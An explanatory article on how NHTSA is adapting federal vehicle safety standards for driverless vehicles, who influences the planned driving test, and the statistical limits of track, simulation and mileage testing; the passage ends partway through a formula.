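# Federal safety standards and independent testing for self-driving vehicles, and who gets to set the tests

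## What federal vehicle safety standards are, and what they do not yet cover

New cars sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover such things as how quickly the brakes must stop the car, how its lamps must work and how well the cabin must protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces them. No standard covers how well a car must drive. For most of its history the agency had no reason to write one, because state-licensed people did the driving. Several companies now run software-driven vehicles on public roads, some without a steering wheel or pedals, and in March 2026 NHTSA started work on a standard for the driving itself. The companies that will have to pass the test know more about automated driving than almost anyone else,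 so they will also have a good deal to say about what it includes.

### The Safety Act and its three conditions

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires NHTSA to set minimum standards for the performance of vehicles and their equipment. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* of December 2025, the agency interprets the word "performance" as a limit on its own power. On this reading, a standard should specify the result a vehicle must achieve and let manufacturers choose the means. Lawyers call this a performance standard, as opposed to a design standard, which prescribes equipment or construction. However, the brake standard has long prescribed a foot pedal, and *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a survey of the agency's plans by the law firm Sidley, describes the FMVSS as containing both design and performance requirements.

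The Act also requires every standard to meet a need for motor vehicle safety, be practicable, and be stated in objective terms (49 U.S.C. 30111). NHTSA confirms in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that any future standard for automated driving will have to meet all three requirements.

A rule meets a safety need if it reduces an actual hazard. It is practicable, roughly, if manufacturers can comply using technology within their reach and at a cost they can bear. It is objective if two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result without having to judge for themselves what counts as a pass. Objectivity is probably the hardest of these conditions to satisfy for driving.

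FMVSS No. 103, the rule on windshield defrosters, is an example of a standard with a clear test. According to NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026), a defroster must clear 80 percent of a critical area of the glass after 20 minutes at about minus 18 degrees Celsius, and 95 percent of a larger area after 40 minutes. Engineers find the borders of those areas by measuring angles from the presumed position of the driver's eyes. Anyone with a cold chamber and a timer can check the result, but an equivalent test for merging onto a busy highway is much less obvious.

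The test procedure must also let a manufacturer find out for itself whether its vehicle complies, because the American system relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the standards. The government does not approve vehicles beforehand. Instead, NHTSA tests vehicles already on the market and investigates defects, and it can force a recall. Europe and many other places use type approval, under which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. Self-certification gets a new vehicle to market quickly, at the risk that a mistake reaches the road before an outsider finds it. Type approval can catch the mistake earlier, but it lets an official, or a laboratory working for one, hold up a company's product.

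### Levels of automation, and one vehicle

SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The most important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road and remains the driver. At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a person can.

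Regulators call a system at Level 3, 4 or 5 an automated driving system, or ADS. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not the system is restricted to a particular operational design domain. An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS should be able to work.

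Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a small electric taxi that illustrates these terms. It has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Software drives it on mapped streets in parts of a few cities, and those streets, together with limits on speed and weather, are its operational design domain. A vehicle with such limits is Level 4, however well it drives within them. The limits can also change. NHTSA observed that a deployment may begin at low speed in one small area and later add entirely different capabilities to the same vehicle.

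Zoox's purpose-built vehicles lack a brake pedal, which a federal standard requires, so the company needed an exemption. An exemption is NHTSA's permission to build or operate vehicles that do not meet every standard. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) said the exemption it gave Zoox in 2025 was the first under this program for a domestic manufacturer and covered every purpose-built Zoox vehicle then on American public roads.

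### When the driver is part of the vehicle

In the United States, the federal government has usually regulated vehicles, and the states have regulated drivers and the use of the roads. NHTSA sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes. States test and license drivers, write traffic codes, register cars and set insurance rules.

With an ADS, both questions are about the same product. A requirement that the software stop for a school bus is a traffic rule and resembles a condition for a license. It also describes what the vehicle can do, which the federal government has regulated since 1966. Both the states and the federal government therefore have a plausible claim to regulate it.

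The Safety Act has a clause on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that once a federal standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard on the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. No federal standard on driving is in effect, so the clause leaves states free to make their own rules for automated vehicles, and many have. In the federal agenda of planned rules, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees, the entry for the future driving standard refers to "a patchwork of State laws and regulations" facing developers.

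A federal driving standard would immediately override any stricter state requirement on the same aspect of driving. It is hard to predict how many state rules would be lost, because courts would have to decide how broad an "aspect of performance" is for behavior such as yielding to pedestrians. People hurt in a crash would mostly keep their right to sue, because under the Act, complying with a standard does not exempt a company from common-law liability. NHTSA mentions an exception for a standard that sets a maximum as well as a minimum, as the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* in 2000. For a company that operates in a dozen states, a federal standard would therefore determine both what its vehicles must do and which state rules no longer apply.

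### Eighty-one standards with a driver written into them

Before NHTSA turned to driving, it had to deal with standards that were written on the assumption that a human would be driving. A vehicle like the one Zoox builds could fail them without being any less safe. The agency ran a research project in several phases to determine the extent of the problem. The researchers reviewed 81 standards with help from dozens of industry and safety experts and published the results in four volumes, the last in December 2025.

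NHTSA describes two kinds of obstacles. Some standards refer to a driver, and others have a test procedure in which a person must operate a control. FMVSS No. 126, on electronic stability control, is of the second kind because its writers assumed a person would turn the steering wheel. For each standard, the researchers looked for "technical translations", or ways to rewrite the text or the test so that it could be used to show that a vehicle without a driver provides the same level of safety. The study did not cover whether the software drives well.

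The agency had already made one round of changes in its 2022 rule on occupant protection (Federal Register, 2022), which rewrote references to such things as the "driver's seat" and "steering wheel" for vehicles that have neither. Sidley's note on the later brake proposal, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists 13 crash-protection standards among those the rule updated. It also highlights the rule's definition of "manually operated driving controls", on which the later proposals depend. These are controls within an occupant's reach that the occupant can use to steer the vehicle or change its speed in real time, whether or not anyone is using them. A vehicle that has such controls must still meet every existing requirement, even if an ADS does all the driving.

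### What the 2026 proposals change

Between March and June 2026 NHTSA proposed to amend five standards for vehicles without manual controls. All five were still proposals when the agency reviewed its progress at the end of July.

FMVSS No. 102, the transmission standard, requires a car to show the driver the gear positions and which one is selected, because a driver who mistakes reverse for drive can cause a crash. In a vehicle without manual controls, the software stores the gear position and does the shifting, so NHTSA would add a clause exempting such vehicles from the display requirement. Without the change, the agency expects that companies would apply for exemptions and leave the display out anyway.

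The proposal on Nos. 103 and 104 goes further and removes whole standards for these vehicles, the ones on defrosting and defogging the windshield and on wiping and washing it. Both exist so that a driver can see out. Companies could still fit wipers for the comfort of passengers, but the wipers would not have to meet any federal requirement. (The proposal also updates test methods for ordinary cars, some of which refer to engineering documents from the 1960s.)

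The agency's reasoning here leaves a gap, because an ADS also needs a clear view of the road, and on some vehicles its cameras and other sensors sit behind the windshield. In March 2026, following an earlier agenda, NHTSA told Congress that the rule would deal with vehicles that had neither manual controls nor outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the glass. The published proposal has no such limit. NHTSA relies instead on its power over defects, and warns that a manufacturer's failure to monitor its sensors and clear them of obstructions "could constitute a vehicle safety defect." That may be enough, but a company must meet a standard's numerical requirements before sale, while a defect case usually begins after something has gone wrong.

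The change to FMVSS No. 110 is the smallest. Every light vehicle carries a placard with tire information on the driver's side. Under NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), a vehicle that has no driver's side could carry the placard on the left, or somewhere else with the agency's approval.

The brake standard, No. 135, is the most substantial of the five. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency announced that it would drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, and would keep the stopping distances as they are. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the details:

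- Equipment on board the vehicle would have to control the brakes. A system that could only send braking signals from outside would not qualify.
- The brake warning light, which today must be in the driver's view, would have to be visible from every seat.
- The parking brake would no longer have to be of the friction type, but it would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, facing either way, by mechanical means alone.

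Besides cost, the firm's reasons for removing the pedal include the risk that a passenger could press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the ADS.

The agency plans more changes of this kind. Sidley counts ten standards to be adapted in the July 2026 agenda, including those on rear visibility and on occupant protection, where the planned change is about sun visors. Some of the proposals plainly suit particular companies. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, names Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox as the vehicles the brake change would help. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, criticizes an October lighting proposal as favoring Tesla.

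### The part that no standard covers

All of these proposals remove obstacles, but none sets a driving test. For a car with a brake pedal, stopping distance is measured from the point where force is applied to the pedal. Under the brake proposal, Crowell & Moring explain, the measurement for a vehicle without a pedal would start when the electronic braking command goes out. Everything before the command is outside the test, so a vehicle whose software mistakes a child running into the road for a plastic bag may never brake and still comply with No. 135. NHTSA says that the amendment would ensure that automated vehicles can stop when commanded, and that requirements for real driving situations are a separate project, which was still at the pre-rule stage in the July agenda.

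The closest existing standard is probably FMVSS No. 127, a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking that tests whether a car detects a hazard and reacts to it. The system must intervene at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 for a pedestrian. But it is a backup for a human driver, and the rule tests only braking, not lane changes, traffic lights or construction zones. The rule is also not yet in force. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in late November NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031, saying the technology had progressed less than the agency expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, found the delay hard to reconcile with the government's hurry to get automated vehicles onto the road.

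In June 2026 the United States also voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The vote did not create an FMVSS. NHTSA would still have to write a domestic rule that meets the Safety Act's three conditions.

Federal regulators still oversee automated driving through crash reports, investigations and recalls after vehicles are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes involving an ADS, and NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes between June and the end of 2025. That count alone is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't account for miles driven or fault. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies, which also covers Level 2 systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

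Exemptions let NHTSA act before vehicles reach the road. When a company asks to sell or commercially deploy vehicles that do not meet every standard, the agency can attach conditions to its permission, and since June 2025 it has been able to adjust them as the software develops. It can limit a company to the operations its system can currently handle and widen the permission later. This is about as close as the federal government now comes to deciding in advance where an automated vehicle may drive. But the agency gets this chance only because the vehicle breaks some other rule, such as one about pedals or wipers. NHTSA expects that once it has finished adapting the standards, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary." A company could then certify a vehicle without manual controls on its own, and the exemption's conditions would no longer apply. Until a driving standard is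 in place, the 2026 proposals would therefore leave the agency with somewhat less say over such vehicles before they reach the road than it has today.

### Two ways to bend a standard

Companies have a lot of money at stake in a rule that decides which vehicles may drive, so they will try to influence it. Much of that influence is ordinary and useful, since the agency needs their data. Regulatory capture is the narrower case in which an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A weak rule that an agency writes in haste or ignorance is not capture, although it can be hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

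Companies could capture a driving standard in two ways. An established company could press for a test that its own vehicles pass but a rival's design cannot, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Or companies could work together to keep the standard low enough that they all meet it easily. The first approach requires a test that is strict, at least where the rival is weak, and the second requires a lenient one, so a standard's strictness is a poor guide to whether it has been captured.

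## How a federal driving test gets written: agency, advisory bodies and public comment

A federal vehicle standard normally goes through research, an advance notice, a proposal, public comment, White House review and a final rule. Petitions and often a lawsuit follow. Companies can take part at every stage. The early stages, when the agency decides what to test, have the fewest rules about who gets heard.

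NHTSA's planned driving standard is titled "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (regulatory number 2127-AM99). The agency announced the work on March 10, 2026, and scheduled the advance notice for October, but the notice does not seem to have come out by early December. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

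### What the agency plans to test

According to the rule's entry in the Office of Management and Budget's agenda, NHTSA first wants comments on how to assess the safety of vehicles with an ADS. Later it expects to choose a set of behavioral competencies, which are specific, testable driving skills such as stopping for a school bus. Each would get an objective, repeatable test, along with metrics to predict safety beforehand and track it afterwards. The tests would also address the areas where the ADS would be the only driver. Morrison's stated goal is that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

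A lot depends on which skills the test covers. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after some of its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A test that included construction zones would have been awkward for Waymo at that point, and a rival without the same problem would have had good reason to ask for one. Both companies could have argued their positions on safety grounds.

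NHTSA labels the rule "deregulatory" even though it would add a test where none exists, presumably because one federal approach would replace many state ones. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May 27, the department must identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke for each new significant regulation, a requirement aimed at rules that add costs. When an agency lacks data on the economic effects of a discretionary rule of that kind, it should also commission studies. Neither provision applies to a deregulatory rule, so NHTSA can write this one faster and with less evidence.

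The entry also lists no effect on any level of government and no federalism issue, although the standard would preempt some state rules. NHTSA may correct this when it proposes a text. If it doesn't, states could miss the chance to comment early, because a 1999 executive order requires agencies to consult state officials early only on rules with federalism implications.

### Before there is a text

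NHTSA has already been through a first round. In an advance notice published in December 2020, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it acknowledged that its earlier regulatory notices had focused more on vehicle design than on the performance of the ADS. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (Auto Innovators), the carmakers' main trade association, replied that it was too soon to decide on new standards. By March 2025, Auto Innovators (2025) had changed its position, writing that manufacturers would need an objective standard to which they could certify their own vehicles. The technology had matured in the meantime, but by then there were also state rules that a federal standard could override.

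In November 2025 NHTSA held a two-day public meeting on its safety research and gave the first day to a workshop on automated driving. Participants discussed nine topics at roundtables, including near-term assessment of ADS performance, the contents of a safety case, emergency responders, and the concerns of state and local governments. A second public meeting followed on March 10, 2026, the day the agency announced the driving standard. NHTSA's administrator held a discussion with the chief executives of Waymo, Zoox and the self-driving truck company Aurora. In the afternoon, NHTSA collected more detailed views on road safety, regulatory barriers and commercial deployment. It kept the public docket open for comments until April 10.

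Anyone could attend these meetings or comment on the docket afterwards. But three companies also spoke with the head of the agency, and a conversation like that has more influence than a written comment. No city or safety group had one, and neither did Tesla, whose Cybercab would presumably face the same test.

The department's procedures also allow staff to meet privately with companies and other interested people at any stage of a rulemaking. If the agency relies on material information from such a meeting, a memorandum describing it must go into the docket, and the agency may ask the company to write the memorandum. An engineer from a robotaxi company might persuade an official that unprotected left turns are not worth testing, and the official might leave them off the list. The agency would then have relied on an argument, possibly without any data to disclose, and it is unclear whether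 the docket would show this.

Any person may also formally petition NHTSA to issue a rule. The petition must include the rule's text or substance, so a company could submit a complete test of its own.

One of two parallel projects that will probably also feed into the standard is new guidance to replace the agency's 2017 document on automated driving. NHTSA said in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it would release drafts chapter by chapter and take comments for a year. Guidance isn't binding, but it settles vocabulary and expectations, and officials who have just finished a chapter on, say, emergency vehicles will probably draw on it when they write a test.

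The other project is the United Nations regulation on automated driving that the United States voted for in June. In January, NHTSA (2026) requested comments on the draft, including on how the American position could relate to future domestic action. Auto Innovators filed its views on February 23 (*Comments to NHTSA on UN Global Technical Regulation on ADS*, 2026). Under the 1998 agreement that governs these global regulations, a country that votes for one must put it through its own process for adopting rules, although it can still decide against it. The United States will therefore have to consider the UN text as a possible federal rule, and companies that influenced the text in Geneva will have had a head start in shaping that rule.

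### The advance notice and the proposal

An advance notice describes a problem, the agency's legal authority and any preliminary information, and asks the public for data and opinions. It does not need to contain a draft rule. This is the natural time for a company to suggest driving scenarios, metrics and test equipment, because the agency has not yet committed to any.

Before NHTSA can propose a rule, it must consult the department's Regulatory Reform Task Force, a group of senior officials that reviews new and existing rules. Outsiders can also send the task force suggestions. The proposal must include the terms of the rule, an analysis of its expected costs and benefits, and the studies, models and private technical standards the agency considered. The agency must also put the material it relied on in the docket, except for anything the law protects from disclosure.

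The public then has time to comment, typically 60 days on a significant rule and at least 90 on one that would cost the economy $500 million or more a year. NHTSA must consider every comment that arrives on time. It limits comments to 15 pages but does not limit attachments, so a company can attach several hundred pages of test-track results. Companies may also file two versions, a complete one for the agency and a redacted one for the public. Without this arrangement they would probably withhold much of their data, but it means that rivals and safety groups may have to argue against evidence they cannot read.

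Commenters can ask for more time. In 2026 Auto Innovators requested an extension for comments on NHTSA's July notice about its framework for automated vehicles, and the agency moved the deadline from August 31 to September 30 (NHTSA, 2026). This is a mild form of influence because an extension applies to everyone. Cities may have benefited too, since the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) published its comments on September 18, after the original deadline.

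Opponents of an expensive rule can use extra procedures to challenge it. If a proposed rule would cost at least $100 million a year, any interested party may petition for a formal hearing, with a neutral presiding officer and cross-examination of witnesses. For rules above $500 million, the U.S. Department of Transportation must grant the request if the petitioner plausibly shows that the rule rests on disputed facts that written comments are unlikely to resolve. Below that level, it may refuse if it explains why in detail. A hearing can expose a bad study, but it can also delay the agency by months.

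For rules in the same cost range, the agency must normally adopt the least costly alternative that achieves the rule's objectives. This may matter more than the hearings, because it makes the wording of the objective so important. "Avoid collisions that a competent driver would avoid" and "comply with traffic law in common situations" would justify quite different tests, and a company that wants the easier one should argue about the objective long before anyone sets a pass mark. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the driving standard will be a major rule.

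### What carmakers and cities ask for

Auto Innovators, the carmakers' group, and NACTO both want a workable federal framework, but they have different concerns. In its 2025 comment on AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program NHTSA had proposed that January, Auto Innovators asked what would make an independent assessor acceptable, what evidence would be enough, and how outside assessment could fit with self-certification. It also asked for efficient review and rules that match those of other countries. These are reasonable requests from companies that must design a vehicle years before selling it.

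*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from NACTO's working group on autonomous vehicles, focuses on safe and accessible service in urban areas and the needs of first responders. Cities run the streets and the fire departments, so they bear the consequences when a driverless car blocks a fire engine. In July Morrison called on companies to fix this problem, and NHTSA planned to meet with developers about it.

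The Safety Act requires the objective test that carmakers have asked for. Such a test also favors skills that engineers can stage the same way every time, such as braking for a dummy at a fixed speed. A fire scene with hoses on the road and an officer waving traffic through varies each time and would be much harder to turn into a repeatable test, so the standard could omit some of what cities care about most, even if no company asks for that.

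Few people comment on less prominent rules. The department's new procedures, which govern every rule its agencies write, drew 18 comments. A March 2026 notice about crash reporting for automated vehicles drew 14 (NHTSA, 2026). A national driving test will surely attract more, but a few well-staffed organizations may still supply most of what officials read on the technical questions.

### After the comments close

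The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before it issues them. NHTSA has classed the driving standard as significant. Anyone may request a meeting with OIRA about a rule under review. Up to two people from the issuing agency may attend, mainly to listen, and the department puts a summary in the docket afterwards. A company that has failed to convince NHTSA's engineers can therefore make its case again, this time largely to economists and White House staff. A city can do the same if someone there is tracking when the draft reaches OIRA.

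In the final rule, the agency must respond to each significant issue commenters raised and explain important changes. Before relying on specialized facts it found after the comment deadline, it has to allow comments on them. If it wants to go beyond what the proposal covered, it should publish a supplemental proposal, because courts expect a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposed one. These requirements make it harder to add a provision for one company at the end, and give companies another reason to submit their ideas early.

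Objectors then have 45 days to petition NHTSA to reconsider. Under the Safety Act, anyone whom the standard adversely affects also has 59 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Judges ask whether the standard meets the Act's conditions, including objectivity, and whether the agency gave adequate reasons. The requirement to give reasons can also help people who want a stricter rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case brought by insurers, the Supreme Court faulted NHTSA for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without a proper explanation. In that case the court had an agency decision to review, and it is much harder to sue an agency for failing to write a standard at all.

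January 2029 is an ambitious target. NHTSA took about two and a half years to finish the automatic emergency braking rule after Congress ordered it in November 2021, even though the agency already had years of research on such brakes and was testing only one skill. A driving standard covers more ground and has no deadline from Congress. If the agency finished it in the last months of 2028, the next Congress could repeal it by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, provided the president signed. Companies that want to be rid of state rules therefore have a reason to push for speed, while those that fear the test can gain a good deal by asking for more study.

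### Advisory committees

An agency that wants collective advice from outsiders can set up an advisory committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires such a committee to have a charter, hold open meetings and keep public records. The committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The Act contains no formula for balance, so the agency decides which points of view count. Courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement.

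The law also does not apply to a public meeting where people give their individual opinions, so NHTSA could hold its March discussion with only three chief executives without breaking any rule requiring balance.

The 1966 Act, as first passed, created a National Motor Vehicle Safety Advisory Council, which no longer exists. The secretary had to consult the council on safety standards. A majority of its members had to represent the general public, including state and local governments, and the remaining seats went to carmakers, parts makers and dealers.

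Today's nearest equivalent is negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency brings the interested parties together to agree on a draft before it proposes a rule. NHTSA has just chosen this method for headlights. *NHTSA Opens for Comments Changing Headlights for Fewer Glaring Errors* (Walford, 2026) reports that the transportation secretary will appoint a committee of up to 18 members from lighting manufacturers, equipment associations, safety organizations, research institutions and engineering groups. The public had until November 9 to comment on the committee's balance or nominate members. NHTSA last used such a committee for lighting in the mid-1990s, which led to a 1997 rule on headlamp aiming.

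The headlight list shows how much the choice of categories matters. Glare is the main public complaint about headlights, and six in ten drivers called it a problem in a February 2026 survey by the motoring association AAA. Yet drivers have no seats of their own and must rely on the safety organizations to speak for them. NHTSA's July summary of its work on the driving standard includes no committee of this kind.

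The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year bill on roads and other transport, would order the Department of Transportation to write a safety standard for trucks and other commercial vehicles at automation Levels 3 to 5. The bill covers vehicles that weigh at least 10,001 pounds or carry many passengers or hazardous materials, which leaves out most robotaxis. An 18-member committee would advise on the rule. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* lists industry, labor organizations, insurers and traffic safety professionals among the committee's members, and Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* adds independent testing and research groups.

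The secretary would have to set up the committee within 90 days of the bill's passage, the committee would have a year to report to Congress, and the standard would be due two years after passage. If the committee's year starts when the secretary creates it, the department would have about nine months after the report to propose a rule, take comments, get it through White House review and finish it. With so little time, officials would probably have to build on the committee's report, so its 18 members would in effect write much of the first draft. The manufacturer would then certify its own vehicle using a safety case, which Sidley distinguishes from the objective requirements in ordinary vehicle standards.

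The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill on May 22, 2026. The full House and the Senate still had to pass it, and congressional leaders hoped to finish by September 30, when the existing transport law was due to expire. The chief executive of the driverless truck industry's association praised the bill, and the truck developers Kodiak and Waabi welcomed the prospect of national rules to replace those that vary by state.

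### Texts that private bodies write

Much of the technical content of American regulation comes from private organizations. At SAE, which defined the levels of automation, committees of volunteer engineers draft, circulate and vote on documents. Many of the volunteers work for companies that make the products covered, although under SAE's rules they take part as individuals. UL, best known for certifying electrical goods, also works through committees. In 2020 it published UL 4600, a standard on what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover.

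A privately written standard becomes law when a regulation names it and requires compliance with it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use such standards where practical. This saves the government the cost of developing its own methods and gives it tests that laboratories already know how to run. But a regulation incorporates a particular edition, which can become outdated. The windshield rules, for example, rely on documents from the 1960s.

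The department can also adopt private technical standards faster than it can make other rules. Its procedures list such adoptions among the noncontroversial matters that can skip the proposal stage. The agency publishes a final rule, which takes effect unless someone notices it and objects in writing within the time allowed. One critical comment is enough to interrupt the process. NHTSA could hardly use this route for the driving standard as a whole, but it might for a later update to a test method.

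For automated driving, the industry is already supplying material. On September 30 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, urged NHTSA to build its guidance on industry best practices, according to Targeted News Service. One can imagine the sequence: companies write down what they do, the agency cites it in guidance, and a later proposal lists it as an available standard. Each step is sensible. Companies do know which practices have worked for them. By the end, however, the definition of adequate driving may be close to a description of what the leading companies already do, which would be comfortable for them and possibly a problem for a newcomer with a different design. (Companies have also packed private committees against a rival on purpose, and some of those cases reached the courts.)

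### Who gets their way

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, Journal of Politics, 2006) is one of the two best-known American studies measuring who influences federal rules. It examined about 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them, and compared what the commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters asked for but showed no such tendency for other commenters. The effect was stronger when a larger share of the comments came from business.

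That is good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence of its cause. The rules averaged fewer than 60 comments each, so the result may not apply to a rule that makes the national news. Businesses may also have submitted better comments. For example, if a carmaker points out that a test dummy falls over in light wind and the agency changes the dummy, the rule has moved towards business without making anyone worse off.

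Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution for *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Administrative Law Review, 2011) and counted the recorded contacts before each proposal. Industry had on average about 170 times as many contacts as public interest groups, and it later filed roughly four fifths of the comments. Some of the early contacts were presumably agency requests for emissions data that only the companies had. Still, the ratio means that on many of these rules officials heard from almost nobody else until they had a draft.

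Neither study covers NHTSA, and influence is hard to prove in a single case, such as the department's 2026 procedures. The American Association of Airport Executives pointed out in *DOT Releases Rule to Limit New Mandates in Guidance Documents* (2026) that the rule was consistent with recommendations it had sent the administration the year before. Those recommendations may have influenced the rule, but it mostly restores procedures that the department had until 2021, and an administration committed to deregulation might well have brought them back without being asked.

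Defenders of extensive industry involvement usually argue that the companies know things the agency needs, and for automated driving this is plainly true. The companies have the driving logs, the records of near misses and the experience of running tests. A standard must be practicable, and NHTSA cannot judge that without knowing what current systems can do and what improvements would cost. Its reviews of exemption requests for driverless vehicles dragged on because officials had to keep going back to applicants for more information. A test written without the companies could easily be one that no laboratory can run, or one that a vehicle can pass and still drive badly.

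The argument is stronger for the companies' data than for their opinions about how strict a test should be, and NHTSA does not have to wait for companies to volunteer the data. Its agenda entry cites section 30166 of the Safety Act among the legal grounds for the driving standard. That section lets NHTSA demand records and reports, and the agency already requires companies to report crashes. If every developer had to report, for example, its failures in construction zones in the same format, no company could send only the flattering part. NHTSA could also compare these reports with the comments it receives.

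## What a driving test can and cannot show

An agency can assess how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives by staging situations on a test track, running the software in simulation, counting crashes on public roads, or reading the developer's safety case. A company can improve its result on any of these without making the ADS drive better, though this is easier with some than with others.

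### Track tests

A track is the obvious place to test behavioral competencies. To test how a vehicle responds to a school bus, engineers would park a bus at the roadside, switch on its red lights, extend its stop arm and send the vehicle towards it at a set speed. Instruments would record whether the vehicle stopped, how far from the bus, and whether it waited until the arm folded in. The result would be a clear pass or fail for that bus, road and speed.

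A single pass is weak evidence that a vehicle will pass reliably. If a vehicle fails each run independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 percent, this chance first drops below 5 percent at the 59th run, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. So a tester who sees 59 passes and no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure.

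For school buses, 5 percent is a terrible rate. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week could drive past almost 50 of them and still be within what the 59 runs support. The same arithmetic also works against good vehicles:

| Actual failure rate | Chance of passing 5 runs | Chance of passing 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 94% |

A short test lets most bad vehicles through, and a long one fails some fairly good ones.

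The test runs need to be independent. The same software on the same track in the same light will do much the same thing 59 times, so 59 identical passes may provide little more evidence than one. To learn how the software handles school buses in general, the tester has to vary the bus, the road, the weather and the traffic in roughly the proportions cars encounter, but nobody has a complete list of those conditions.

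A company that knows the test can prepare for it without cheating. Its engineers can collect thousands of images of the test bus and practice the approach until the software never misses. The vehicle will then handle that bus, but perhaps not a short one from a rural district with a faded stop arm. A dishonest company could write software that recognizes the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

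### Simulation

In simulation, a developer runs its driving software in a digital scene built from a scenario and models of what the sensors would detect, how the vehicle brakes and steers, and how other road users behave. The output is usually a count of collisions, which the developer can compare with how a reference driver would have done. In Waymo's own assessments of collision avoidance, the reference driver is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard, which sets a higher standard than the average motorist would.

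Simulation solves the shortage of runs, because a developer can quickly repeat the school bus test 299 times and change the weather or park a van in front of the stop arm. But even a million runs only show how the software behaves in the simulated world. If the sensor model is wrong about how a wet stop arm looks to a camera, every run contains the same error. When a developer replays recorded traffic, the recorded driver behind will not react if the software brakes earlier than the original car did. Simulations also leave out rare situations that nobody thought to include.

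The developer normally owns both the simulator and the software, and it can train the software on the same scenarios it later reports results from. An outside laboratory would struggle to repeat those results without the company's sensor models. It would therefore be hard to base a federal pass-or-fail test on simulation. NHTSA could still make some use of it, for example by asking a developer to use its simulator to predict track results and then checking how close the predictions came.

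### How many miles it takes

Road statistics avoid the problem of realism because the roads and the other drivers are real, but serious crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the consequences of that rarity in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

Let F be the human death rate per mile. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would get through n miles without a death with a probability of about e^(−nF). To be confident at level C that the fleet is safer, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

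n = −ln(1 − C) / F

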